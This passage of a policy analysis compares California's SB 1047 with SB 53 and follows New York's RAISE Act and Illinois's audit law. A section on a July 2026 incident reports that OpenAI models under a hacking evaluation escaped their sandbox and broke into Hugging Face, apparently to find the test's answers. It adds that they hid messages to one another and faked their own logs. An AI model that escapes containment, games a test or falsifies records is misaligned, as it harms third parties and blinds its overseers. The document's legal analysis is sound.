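
Twelve of the 20 main provisions in the enrolled SB 1047 have a counterpart in SB 53, but only three are more or less intact. The eight without a counterpart include the ban on releasing dangerous models, the audits and the checks on cloud customers.

The table compares the enrolled text of SB 1047, from the California Legislature, with the enacted text of SB 53, from LegiScan. It leaves out the opening findings, minor definitions and standard legal clauses.

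| Provision | Enrolled SB 1047 | SB 53 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models over 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million in computing | Models over 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Narrowed |
| Updating the thresholds | An agency resets the FLOP figures every year | A department advises the Legislature every year | Replaced by a substitute |
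| Harms that count | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | Narrowed |
| Safety framework | Must set out protections that amount to reasonable care | Must describe the developer's approach | Narrowed |
| Publishing the framework | Redacted copy, with changes published within 30 days | The same, with reasons for the changes | Same mechanism |
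| Security | Reasonable protection against theft and misuse | Description of how the developer secures unreleased model weights | Narrowed |
| Tests before release | Assessment, with records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Published summary of any assessments | Replaced by a substitute |
| Reasonable care | Required | None | Dropped |
| Ban on release | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Dropped |
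| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to carry it out | None | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Statement of compliance | Signed by a senior executive every year | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Narrowed |
| False statements | Banned if they concern the safety framework and break another state law | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk or the framework | Same mechanism |
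| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees who work on safety risks | Narrowed |
| Customer checks | Required of companies that rent out large computing clusters | None | Dropped |
| Oversight board | Nine members approve state rules and guidance | None | Dropped |
| CalCompute | A consortium plans a public computing cluster | The same | Same words |
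| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, or 30% for repeats, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm | Narrowed |
| Court orders and damages | The Attorney General can seek both | None, except court orders to protect whistleblowers | Dropped |

### Companies and harms

SB 53 replaced SB 1047's training-cost threshold with one based on the developer's revenue. A start-up that spent $150 million on computing to train one model and had $100 million in annual revenue would have been subject to every duty in SB 1047. Under SB 53 it would have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The state couldn't fine it under SB 53 for ignoring the first three, because the penalty clause applies only to developers with more than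 $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 1047 would not have covered a company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model past 10^26 FLOP for $60 million, but SB 53 applies to it in full. As computing gets cheaper, more models will fall into this group. The change therefore goes a little way towards answering Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models.

The two bills also count computation differently. SB 53 adds the computation used in the original training to that used in any later training the developer applies to the model. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP in its original training and 4 × 10^25 in later training is therefore over the threshold. SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuning that applied only to models already over the threshold, so it probably would not have covered this model.

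SB 53 doubles SB 1047's damage threshold and requires the damage to come from a single incident. An attack that cost $700 million and hurt nobody could have counted as a covered harm under SB 1047 but can't under SB 53. SB 53 also drops the clause covering other harms of comparable severity.

The narrower coverage of cyberattacks may matter more. SB 1047 covered attacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out, and attacks for which it gave people "precise instructions". SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal group used a model to plan an attack on a power grid and then carried it out themselves, the attack would seem to fall outside SB 53, however much damage it did.

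SB 53 is broader in one respect, since it covers mass harm from a model that evades its developer's or user's control, whether or not the model's conduct would be a crime if a person did it. It also sets a casualty threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, so it is unclear which threshold is higher.

### From a standard of care to a published plan

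SB 1047 and SB 53 both require a developer to write a safety framework and follow it. SB 1047 also requires the framework's protections to be good enough that carrying them out would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care.

SB 53 instead lists ten subjects that the framework must address, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it handles the risks of using models internally.

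SB 53 leaves in place developers' duty to take reasonable care under ordinary accident law, but a suit under that law generally requires that someone was harmed. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue a careless developer before anyone was harmed and ask the court to order changes to its practices.

SB 53 does not prohibit a company from releasing a model it knows to be dangerous. The closest requirement is that the company describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. If its framework commits it to holding back any model above a certain threshold, the state can fine the company for breaking that commitment.

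The company could also weaken the promise, release the model and tell the public afterwards, because it has 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (July 2026) cited a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models crossed certain lines.

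The shutdown requirement was probably the easiest of the dropped duties to meet, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can usually turn it off. Its main value may have been making the company decide in advance when to shut a model down, since SB 1047 required the company's framework to describe those conditions.

### Outside checks

The table lists SB 1047's audits as dropped, although one could call SB 53's requirement to describe the use of third parties a narrowed version of them. They are listed as dropped because the auditors would have checked whether the company was obeying the law, while the third parties in SB 53 study how dangerous the model is.

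SB 53 divides oversight among existing bodies. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, the Department of Technology advises on who should be covered, and the Attorney General sues violators. None of them can set safety standards.

SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's provision letting the Attorney General see the full safety framework on request. It requires companies to explain what kind of information they removed from the public version and why, and to keep the original for five years, but not to hand it over. The Attorney General can still demand documents in an investigation.

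SB 53 does not replace the customer checks and puts no duties on cloud companies. If a developer without a public profile rents enough computing power to train a frontier model, California will learn of it only if the developer comes forward or someone else reports it.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 gives companies longer to report incidents, but its larger change is to narrow what they must report. Under SB 1047, an incident was reportable if it "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. Of the four kinds of incident in SB 53, two require that someone has died or been injured, and a third requires that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, covers events that haven't hurt anyone.

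The 24-hour deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It is shorter than SB 1047's 72 hours, but it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a company found that someone had stolen its model's weights, and feared that the thief would use them to build a weapon, this rule would not require it to tell anyone until the theft led to a death or injury.

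SB 1047's reporting period would have started once a developer had good reason to believe that an incident had happened, while SB 53's starts when the developer discovers it. A company that overlooked warning signs could therefore have missed SB 1047's deadline before it fully understood what had happened.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees who work on safety risks. An engineer in another department who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking. That law may not protect the engineer if the danger breaks no law.

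SB 53 spells out some protections for covered employees that SB 1047 didn't. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to being punished, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

### What a violation costs

SB 1047's penalties grew with the cost of the computing power used to train the model, while SB 53 has a flat maximum.

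| Cost of computing | SB 1047, first violation | SB 1047, each later violation | SB 53, any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $1 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $1 million |

A developer that broke the law twice with a model that cost $100 million to train would have faced up to $40 million in fines under SB 1047 and faces up to $2 million under SB 53. For a $1 billion model, the maximums are $400 million and $2 million. SB 53 fines only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum for one violation is always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

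These figures are for the worst violations, because SB 1047's percentage penalties would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 1047, if a company failed to publish its framework, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order publication but not to impose such a fine. SB 53 therefore penalizes missing documents more heavily than SB 1047 would have, but its penalties for disasters are much lower.

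Dropping SB 1047's provisions for court orders and damages may matter as much as reducing the fines. A company with billions in revenue can afford a $1 million fine, but under SB 1047 a court could have ordered it to stop. SB 53 leaves the state's other laws in place, so the Attorney General can still seek an order under those.

### What SB 53 added

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model. Every frontier developer must state the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions on use and a few other basic facts. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies can include all this in the "system cards" that many of them already publish with new models.

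SB 53's transparency report partly replaces the testing records that SB 1047 would have required. Companies would have kept those records themselves, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The report's summaries contain less detail, but anyone can read them.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. This gives the state some information about unreleased models. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule".

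SB 53's ban on false statements is stronger than SB 1047's. SB 1047 would have banned misleading statements about a developer's safety framework only if they already violated another state law. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk without that condition, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that claims to follow its framework when it doesn't can be fined both for the false claim and for not following the framework.

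From January 2027, the emergency office must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries leave out names.

### How much of SB 1047 survived

Of the 20 provisions, SB 53 kept one in the same words and two with the same mechanism. It narrowed seven, replaced two and dropped eight. The share of SB 1047 that survived is 60 percent (12 of 20) counting the narrowed and replaced provisions, or 15 percent (3 of 20) without them.

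These figures count CalCompute, which puts no duty on any AI company, the same as the ban on release. A weighted count can correct for that. Suppose three points go to each of the six provisions that set limits on how a company could build, protect or release a model: the safety framework, security, tests, reasonable care, the release ban and the shutdown capability. Coverage, the updating of thresholds, the definition of harm and CalCompute get one point each, because they require nothing of developers by themselves. The other ten provisions get two points each, for a total of 42.

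The introduced version of SB 1047 is another possible baseline. The closest version with a full legislative analysis is that of 20 March 2024, six weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes it. Nine of its main features have counterparts in the enrolled bill: coverage, the state overseer, the developer's declaration, the ban on going ahead despite an unreasonable risk, audits, the safety framework, penalties, customer checks and CalCompute.

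| Way of counting | Came back intact | Came back in any form |
|---|---|---|
| 20 provisions, all equal | 3 of 20 (15%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 20 provisions, weighted | 5 of 42 points (12%) | 23 of 42 points (55%) |
| Only the six limits on building and release | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Nine main features, enrolled bill | 1 of 9 (11%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Nine main features, March 2024 | 0 of 9 | 5 of 9 (56%) |

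Weighting only slightly lowers the share that survived. What counts as survival matters far more, because the three limits that came back are now duties to describe or summarise what the company does.

SB 53 seems to have kept a larger share of the harsher March 2024 version of SB 1047 than of the milder enrolled bill, because of how audits are counted. The March version called for audits only "as appropriate", which is close to SB 53's requirement to describe the use of third parties, so they count as kept. The enrolled bill required yearly audits, so in that comparison they count as dropped. The share also doesn't measure how demanding the lost duties were. Losing the March version's certificate signed under penalty of perjury counts no more than losing a signed statement, and losing its ban on training some models counts no more than losing a release ban.

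### Is disclosure enough?

Critics of SB 53 argue that the less important provisions survived. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rated the law on ten principles using a four-level scale. It rated security, transparency and cooperation "partial", the highest rating any principle received. It rated five principles, including safety and accountability, "vague" and two "absent". According to the analysis, SB 1047 would have scored higher on safety because of its release ban, on accountability because of its audits and on governance because of its board.

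Only part of the low score reflects what California gave up after the veto. The two principles rated "absent" cover the origin and quality of training data and whether people can understand how a model reaches its answers, and SB 1047 didn't address those subjects either.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but opposes using it as a model for federal law. It points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, tips and its own suspicions. A company could publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If a company finds that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 doesn't require it to do anything about the risk. The group also quotes Newsom, who said the law "does a little, not enough".

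Under SB 53, a company could legally publish a framework saying that it does nothing, but this is unlikely because regulators, journalists and anyone suing it could use that statement against the company. The more realistic worry is a framework so vague that nobody could show the company broke it. SB 1047 would have required enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company followed its framework, but SB 53 has no such rule.

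The main defence of SB 53 is that it was meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what they do. Lawmakers can use these disclosures to write better rules. A standard of care written in 2024 might have been wrong, and the Legislature would then have had to undo it.

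Several of the Carnegie writers helped shape the approach they are defending. Singer co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of the three people who led that work. They say that even with SB 53, California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Both sides agree that disclosure alone won't control the risks, but they disagree about whether SB 53 gives the state enough information to learn from. Carnegie's phrase "trust but verify" only partly fits the law, because officials can review the reports they receive but can't inspect a company or require an audit. If companies leave out important facts, the state may not find out, and later rules will rest on poor evidence.

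### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law's first effect was to make an existing practice compulsory. In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

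The number of incident reports is not public. California exempts them from its public records law, and the first yearly summary isn't due until 2027.

The hardest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them. It ran them in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They were apparently looking for the answers to the evaluation. KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions.

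OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The office's position is weaker on deception. Mission Local, citing the evaluation group METR, reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, and KQED read that exclusion as covering this kind of test. But OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so the state could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. It would still have to show that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

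In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, but he later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is not a neutral judge, but the text of SB 1047 supports him. The incidents it listed included a model acting on its own other than at a user's request and a critical failure of controls, and the attack would fit both. The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and a regulator could plausibly have found that it did.

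SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack. Its release ban exempted "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was testing the models, not releasing them. The state could have argued that testing dangerous models in a poorly contained environment was unreasonable, or that the company's security was inadequate. A yearly audit might have caught the weakness, but only if the auditor had examined the affected system while the weakness was present.

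The episode offers supporters of disclosure mixed evidence. What the public knows about the attack came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers whom OpenAI gave limited access, and none of it came from SB 53's incident reports. The law may have done more through its frameworks. In August OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability and that it had paused some internal work on the model, according to Fortune (2026). However, companies had such thresholds before SB 53, so the pause can't be credited to the law.

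Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and sued OpenAI in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that for weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. If that is true, SB 1047's clock might have started before Hugging Face raised the alarm. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

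The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the unfair competition law also covers business conduct that breaks other laws. But the state is seeking a court order, and SB 53 provides only for fines of up to $1 million.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". That is true of the law's coverage, on which the Department of Technology advises every year. But the department's yearly advice does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which kept the Hugging Face attack out of the state's reports.

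## New York's RAISE Act and the use of SB 53 as a template

New York's first frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, borrowed heavily from SB 1047, and the resulting law borrows even more heavily from SB 53. Legislators introduced the bill in March 2025, five months after Newsom's veto, and passed it in June with a ban on releasing dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after legislators agreed to replace nearly all of its text with an adapted version of SB 53, which California had enacted in September.

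### Two kinds of precedent

Here, a precedent is an earlier bill or law that lawmakers elsewhere use as a starting point or as a reason to act. Unlike a court precedent, which later judges have to follow, it isn't binding, so New York lawmakers can ignore California's laws.

Drafters can reuse a failed bill's wording and the arguments made for it, and they can learn from the objections that defeated it. Two months before the veto, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that SB 1047 could be a model for other legislatures even if it failed. The objections may be more useful than the wording, because they show which provisions will be hardest to defend.

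An enacted law, unlike a failed bill, is evidence that a governor will sign something like it. It also lets a governor who dislikes the bill on her desk ask for another state's law instead of drafting her own, and say that companies will then face a single set of rules. Newsom encouraged this when he signed SB 53 by describing it as a blueprint for other states, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide to the law from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

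### The March 2025 bill

Two Democrats, Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate, sponsored the bill. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) called it "inspired by" SB 1047, and the two bills had the same main duties. Developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing to train would have to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", a term SB 1047 also used.

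"Inspired by" is MultiState's description, and neither sponsor seems to have said publicly which text his staff worked from. The link to SB 1047 is therefore an inference, but the wording strongly supports it. The New York bill lists the same four kinds of reportable incident as SB 1047, in the same order. Its clause on model weights, which runs from theft and misappropriation to "escape", matches sixteen consecutive words of the California clause.

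A revised New York State Senate print of the bill, S6953-A, has an even longer match. It repeats 28 words of SB 1047's clause on letting outsiders check compliance with the safety framework, adding only "large" before "developer".

Bores and Gounardes also seem to have used the list of objections. Their bill had no shutdown requirement, no customer checks for cloud companies and no new oversight board. According to an analysis published by Mondaq (2025), the bill "appears crafted to address specific criticisms" of SB 1047.

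The New York bill partly answered Newsom's complaint that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Under the bill, a small model trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called "knowledge distillation", counted as a frontier model too. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a firm that had spent only $6 million, all of it on imitating someone else's model, would have had no duties.

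### What the Legislature cut before June

The Senate passed the bill on 12 June by a near-unanimous vote, as Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, reported. By then the sponsors had removed two of the four duties that Bores had called "the bare minimum". MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) described the cuts:

- The yearly audits went, after concerns about their cost and usefulness. An industry coalition had objected to them by section number, in a letter described in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, but nothing shows that the letter decided the matter.
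- The whistleblower protections went too. Bores said his office believed that New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in question.

Less-noticed cuts removed the clause requiring a checkable framework and the duty to write a framework before training a first frontier model. It also became much harder to hold a developer responsible when someone else misused its model. Under S6953-A, it was enough that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text both houses passed, requires that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and that better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

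The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December was S6953-B, whose text contains neither audits nor whistleblower protections. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) states that the signed law contained both and that the 2026 amendment removed them. Its description matches S6953-A instead, including a $5 million cost test that appears only in that version.

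Staff of California's Assembly privacy committee seem to have made the same mistake in July 2025, when they cited New York's audits as one reason to add audits to SB 53. New York's Legislature had dropped its audits a month earlier.

The June text was still much stricter than SB 53 would be. It kept the ban on release and required "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The Attorney General could see the safety framework with almost no redactions and could ask a court to order compliance.

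### Where the fines came from

The June text set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 set them at 10 and 30 percent of the training cost, which comes to the same amounts for a $100 million training run, about the cheapest that bill covered.

The New York drafters may have converted SB 1047's percentages into dollars, but that remains a guess unless one of them explains the figures. The March version of the RAISE Act had its own rates of 5 and 15 percent, which give $5 million and $15 million on a $100 million training run, and $10 million and $30 million on a $200 million run. The drafters could have been converting those rates for a typical developer, or choosing round numbers.

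The ratio between the maximum penalties for first and repeat violations is better evidence of the source of New York's penalties than the amounts are. In SB 1047 and in every version of the RAISE Act with known penalties, the maximum for a repeat violation is three times the maximum for a first one. SB 53 has one maximum for all violations. New York's final law cut the amounts by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the ratio.

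New York's June text capped fines at fixed amounts, which were lower for the biggest developers than SB 1047's percentage-based caps. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, while New York's text allowed up to $10 million. But New York's fines did not depend on harm. A company that only failed to publish its framework could have faced the $10 million maximum, although the amount had to reflect how serious the violation was.

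### The governor's redraft

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, while California's must accept or reject it as written. By custom, New York's Legislature holds a bill until the governor asks for it, which can be as late as the end of the year. She can then offer to sign if legislative leaders promise to pass a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that makes the changes she wants. MultiState reported that Hochul had demanded such changes to about one bill in seven, more than any earlier governor.

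When the RAISE Act passed in June 2025, no state had a frontier AI law, and SB 53 still covered little besides whistleblowers and CalCompute. If Hochul had been required to decide that summer, she would have had no enacted text to propose in place of the RAISE Act. By December, SB 53 had become law, so she could propose its text instead.

Hochul's redraft replaced the whole bill with text nearly word for word from SB 53, according to people who had seen it, cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. The redraft dropped the ban on release and the requirement for safety standards that reasonably reduce risk. Axios' source said it also dropped incident reporting, but Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that it gave companies 15 days to report incidents. Both accounts can be right if the source meant the June bill's broad list of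 incidents, most of which SB 53 leaves out.

In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This was a fair criticism of the safety framework requirement, since the June text asked for "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately" reduce risk, while SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. Her objection is less convincing as a reason for deleting the Attorney General's right to see the framework, because that provision was specific.

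Unlike in Cameron's model of vetoes, the governor made the offer. Route Fifty reported that she at first treated it as final. The legislators could have refused, but they would probably have ended up with no law.

### What the legislators won back

The sponsors got several changes before Hochul signed on 19 December. The Legislature then passed the agreed text as S8828, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The table compares the versions with the two California bills.

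| Version | Main duties apply to | Ban on release | Audits | Whistleblower rules | Incident deadline | Maximum fine (first, later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled | Models over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing | Yes | Yearly | Yes | 72 hours | 10%, 30% of computing cost, after harm or an imminent threat |
| RAISE, March 2025 | Same model test, for developers with over $100 million in total computing costs | Yes | Yearly | Yes | 72 hours | 5%, 15% of computing cost |
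| RAISE, passed June 2025 | Same | Yes | None | None | 72 hours | $10 million, $30 million |
| Governor's redraft, December 2025 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | None | None | Not reported | 15 days | Not reported |
| RAISE, as amended March 2026 | Developers of models over 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in revenue | None | None | None | 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million |
| SB 53 | Same as amended RAISE | None | None | Yes, for safety staff | 15 days | $1 million for any violation |

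The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June text and replaces it. Most of the new text copies SB 53, including parts with no legal effect, such as the findings. The findings in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) end by stating that lawmakers intend to create more transparency, but that collective safety also depends on developers taking due care. New York's findings end with the same sentence, with "and" in place of "but".

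Other small wording changes matter more. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject in their framework, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A vague framework would be easier to challenge in New York, though a court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

In SB 53, the reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident. In the amended RAISE Act, it starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. That phrase comes from SB 1047 and does not appear in SB 53. Route Fifty reported that Hochul's redraft required a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. The legislators therefore had to bargain for the phrase.

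This is the clearest case of another state's law taking wording from SB 1047 rather than from SB 53. The 72-hour limit alone would be weak evidence, but an independent drafter would be unlikely to choose both the same limit and the same phrase.

Legislators restored the 72-hour deadline but not the earlier list of reportable incidents. The amended law uses SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, under which most events count only if someone has died or been injured. If a developer had good reason to believe that a thief had copied its model's weights, the June text would have given it 72 hours to tell the state, provided the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law doesn't require the developer to report the theft unless someone dies or is injured as a result.

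Whistleblower protection is the one area where New York ended up with less than California. The Legislature cut its own version in June, and S8828 leaves out SB 53's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* both confirm that the final law has no whistleblower protections. If Bores was right about the state's labour law, little is missing, but S6953-A would also have protected unpaid advisers and explicitly allowed employees to report a danger even if the company was obeying the law.

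New York's law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer it. Fees on large developers will fund the office. Those developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and the office can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file.

The office can write rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", while California's emergency office can write rules only for a narrow purpose. The New York office must also approve any change in how often a developer sends summaries of its internal risk assessments. In California, the developer can choose any reasonable schedule.

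This power could narrow the gap between the amended law and the June text. For example, the office might ask for full safety frameworks, since the statute mentions sending frameworks to it. It probably could not restore the ban on release, because its rules must implement the law as written.

### Eight days in March

The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law. Counting from 19 December 2025, that was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. A ban on releasing dangerous models therefore seems to have been legally in force in New York for about a week, though the state was never likely to enforce it because both houses had already passed the replacement.

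Without the deal, the June text would also have been in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its list of incidents was close to SB 1047's, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours if those models counted as operating in New York. The amended law was not in force then, but it uses the same definition under which California's emergency office decided that no report was due.

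### Cover and ceiling

SB 53 made it easier for Hochul to sign the RAISE Act because it gave her a model that AI companies could accept. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, SB 1047, after heavy lobbying, and MultiState expected a comparable campaign in New York. Opponents ran one, and a political group attacked Bores in the congressional race he had entered. But by December, according to Axios, AI companies and start-ups were pressing for major changes and suggesting that the bill follow SB 53 more closely.

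Hochul also avoided the risk of being the first governor to sign such a law. She could tell companies that their California compliance work would mostly carry over, and tell the public that New York was acting while the federal government was not. President Trump was preparing an order against state AI laws at the time, and the usual complaint that such laws create a patchwork is weaker when two large states have nearly the same one.

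SB 53 also gave Governor Hochul a weaker text to substitute for the bill the Legislature had already passed. Without it, she would have had to strike provisions one at a time and defend each deletion. A complete substitute removed them all at once, including those that had attracted little argument. She could also present the change as alignment with California rather than as weakening a safety bill.

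The same trade-off affects which companies are covered. The June text based coverage on how much a company spent on computing, so it would have reached a heavily funded laboratory with few sales, and possibly foreign developers such as DeepSeek. Under the revenue test, such companies have only the basic duties.

Bores said the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in industry had claimed, but a first step. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' announcement, lists the 72-hour deadline, the higher fines and the new office as improvements on California's law. These are real improvements, but they concern how much the state learns and how it enforces the law. None of them limits what a company may build or release, and on that question New York's final law goes no further than California's.

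Whether New York gained or lost from SB 53 depends on what Hochul would have done without it. As an invented example, suppose that on a scale of strictness no law is 0, the June text is 8, SB 53 is 4 and the amended law is 5. Suppose also that without SB 53, Hochul would either have vetoed the bill or bargained it down to 7. The sponsors could then have expected 7 multiplied by the chance of a signature, which is better than 5 only if that chance was above about 71 percent. The more likely someone thinks a veto was, the more reason they have to see SB 53 as a gain for New York.

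Hochul often rewrites bills, so she did not need California's text to avoid a veto, and nearly the whole Senate had voted for this one. But she also vetoed a ban on non-compete agreements that legislators passed in June 2023, after waiting until 22 December to request the bill. Without SB 53, some kind of frontier AI law was probably still more likely than not, but far from certain. Hochul might also have insisted on deleting the ban on release whatever California had done, in which case New York lost only the smaller provisions because of SB 53.

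New York's law has since become a precedent too. Legislators in other states can cite it to support a 72-hour deadline, a dedicated regulator or higher fines for repeat violations, while a governor who wants a milder bill can point out that neither New York nor California bans the release of a dangerous model.

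## Audits and other dropped provisions that returned in 2026

New York's legislators removed independent audits from the RAISE Act in June 2025, and California's removed them from SB 53 about two months later. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026 as part of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which is the third state law on frontier models and the first to make developers hire an outsider to check their compliance. Three other parts of SB 1047 have not returned in any state's frontier AI law: the shutdown capability, the checks on cloud customers and liability for harm.

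### The history of the audit requirement

The first outline, SB 294, which Wiener published in September 2023, already included a reviewing body that would conduct audits. Later drafts differed on when audits should begin and what auditors should examine.

| Bill | Audits start | What the auditor checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled August 2024 | 2026 | All the developer's main duties, including reasonable care and the release ban | Newsom vetoed the bill |
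| RAISE Act, March 2025 | Once in force | Compliance with the bill | Sponsors removed audits by June 2025 |
| SB 53, July 2025 | 2030 | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and whether the framework is clear enough to tell | Legislators removed audits around the end of August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2028 | Compliance with the act, mainly its rules on safety frameworks and public statements | Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 |

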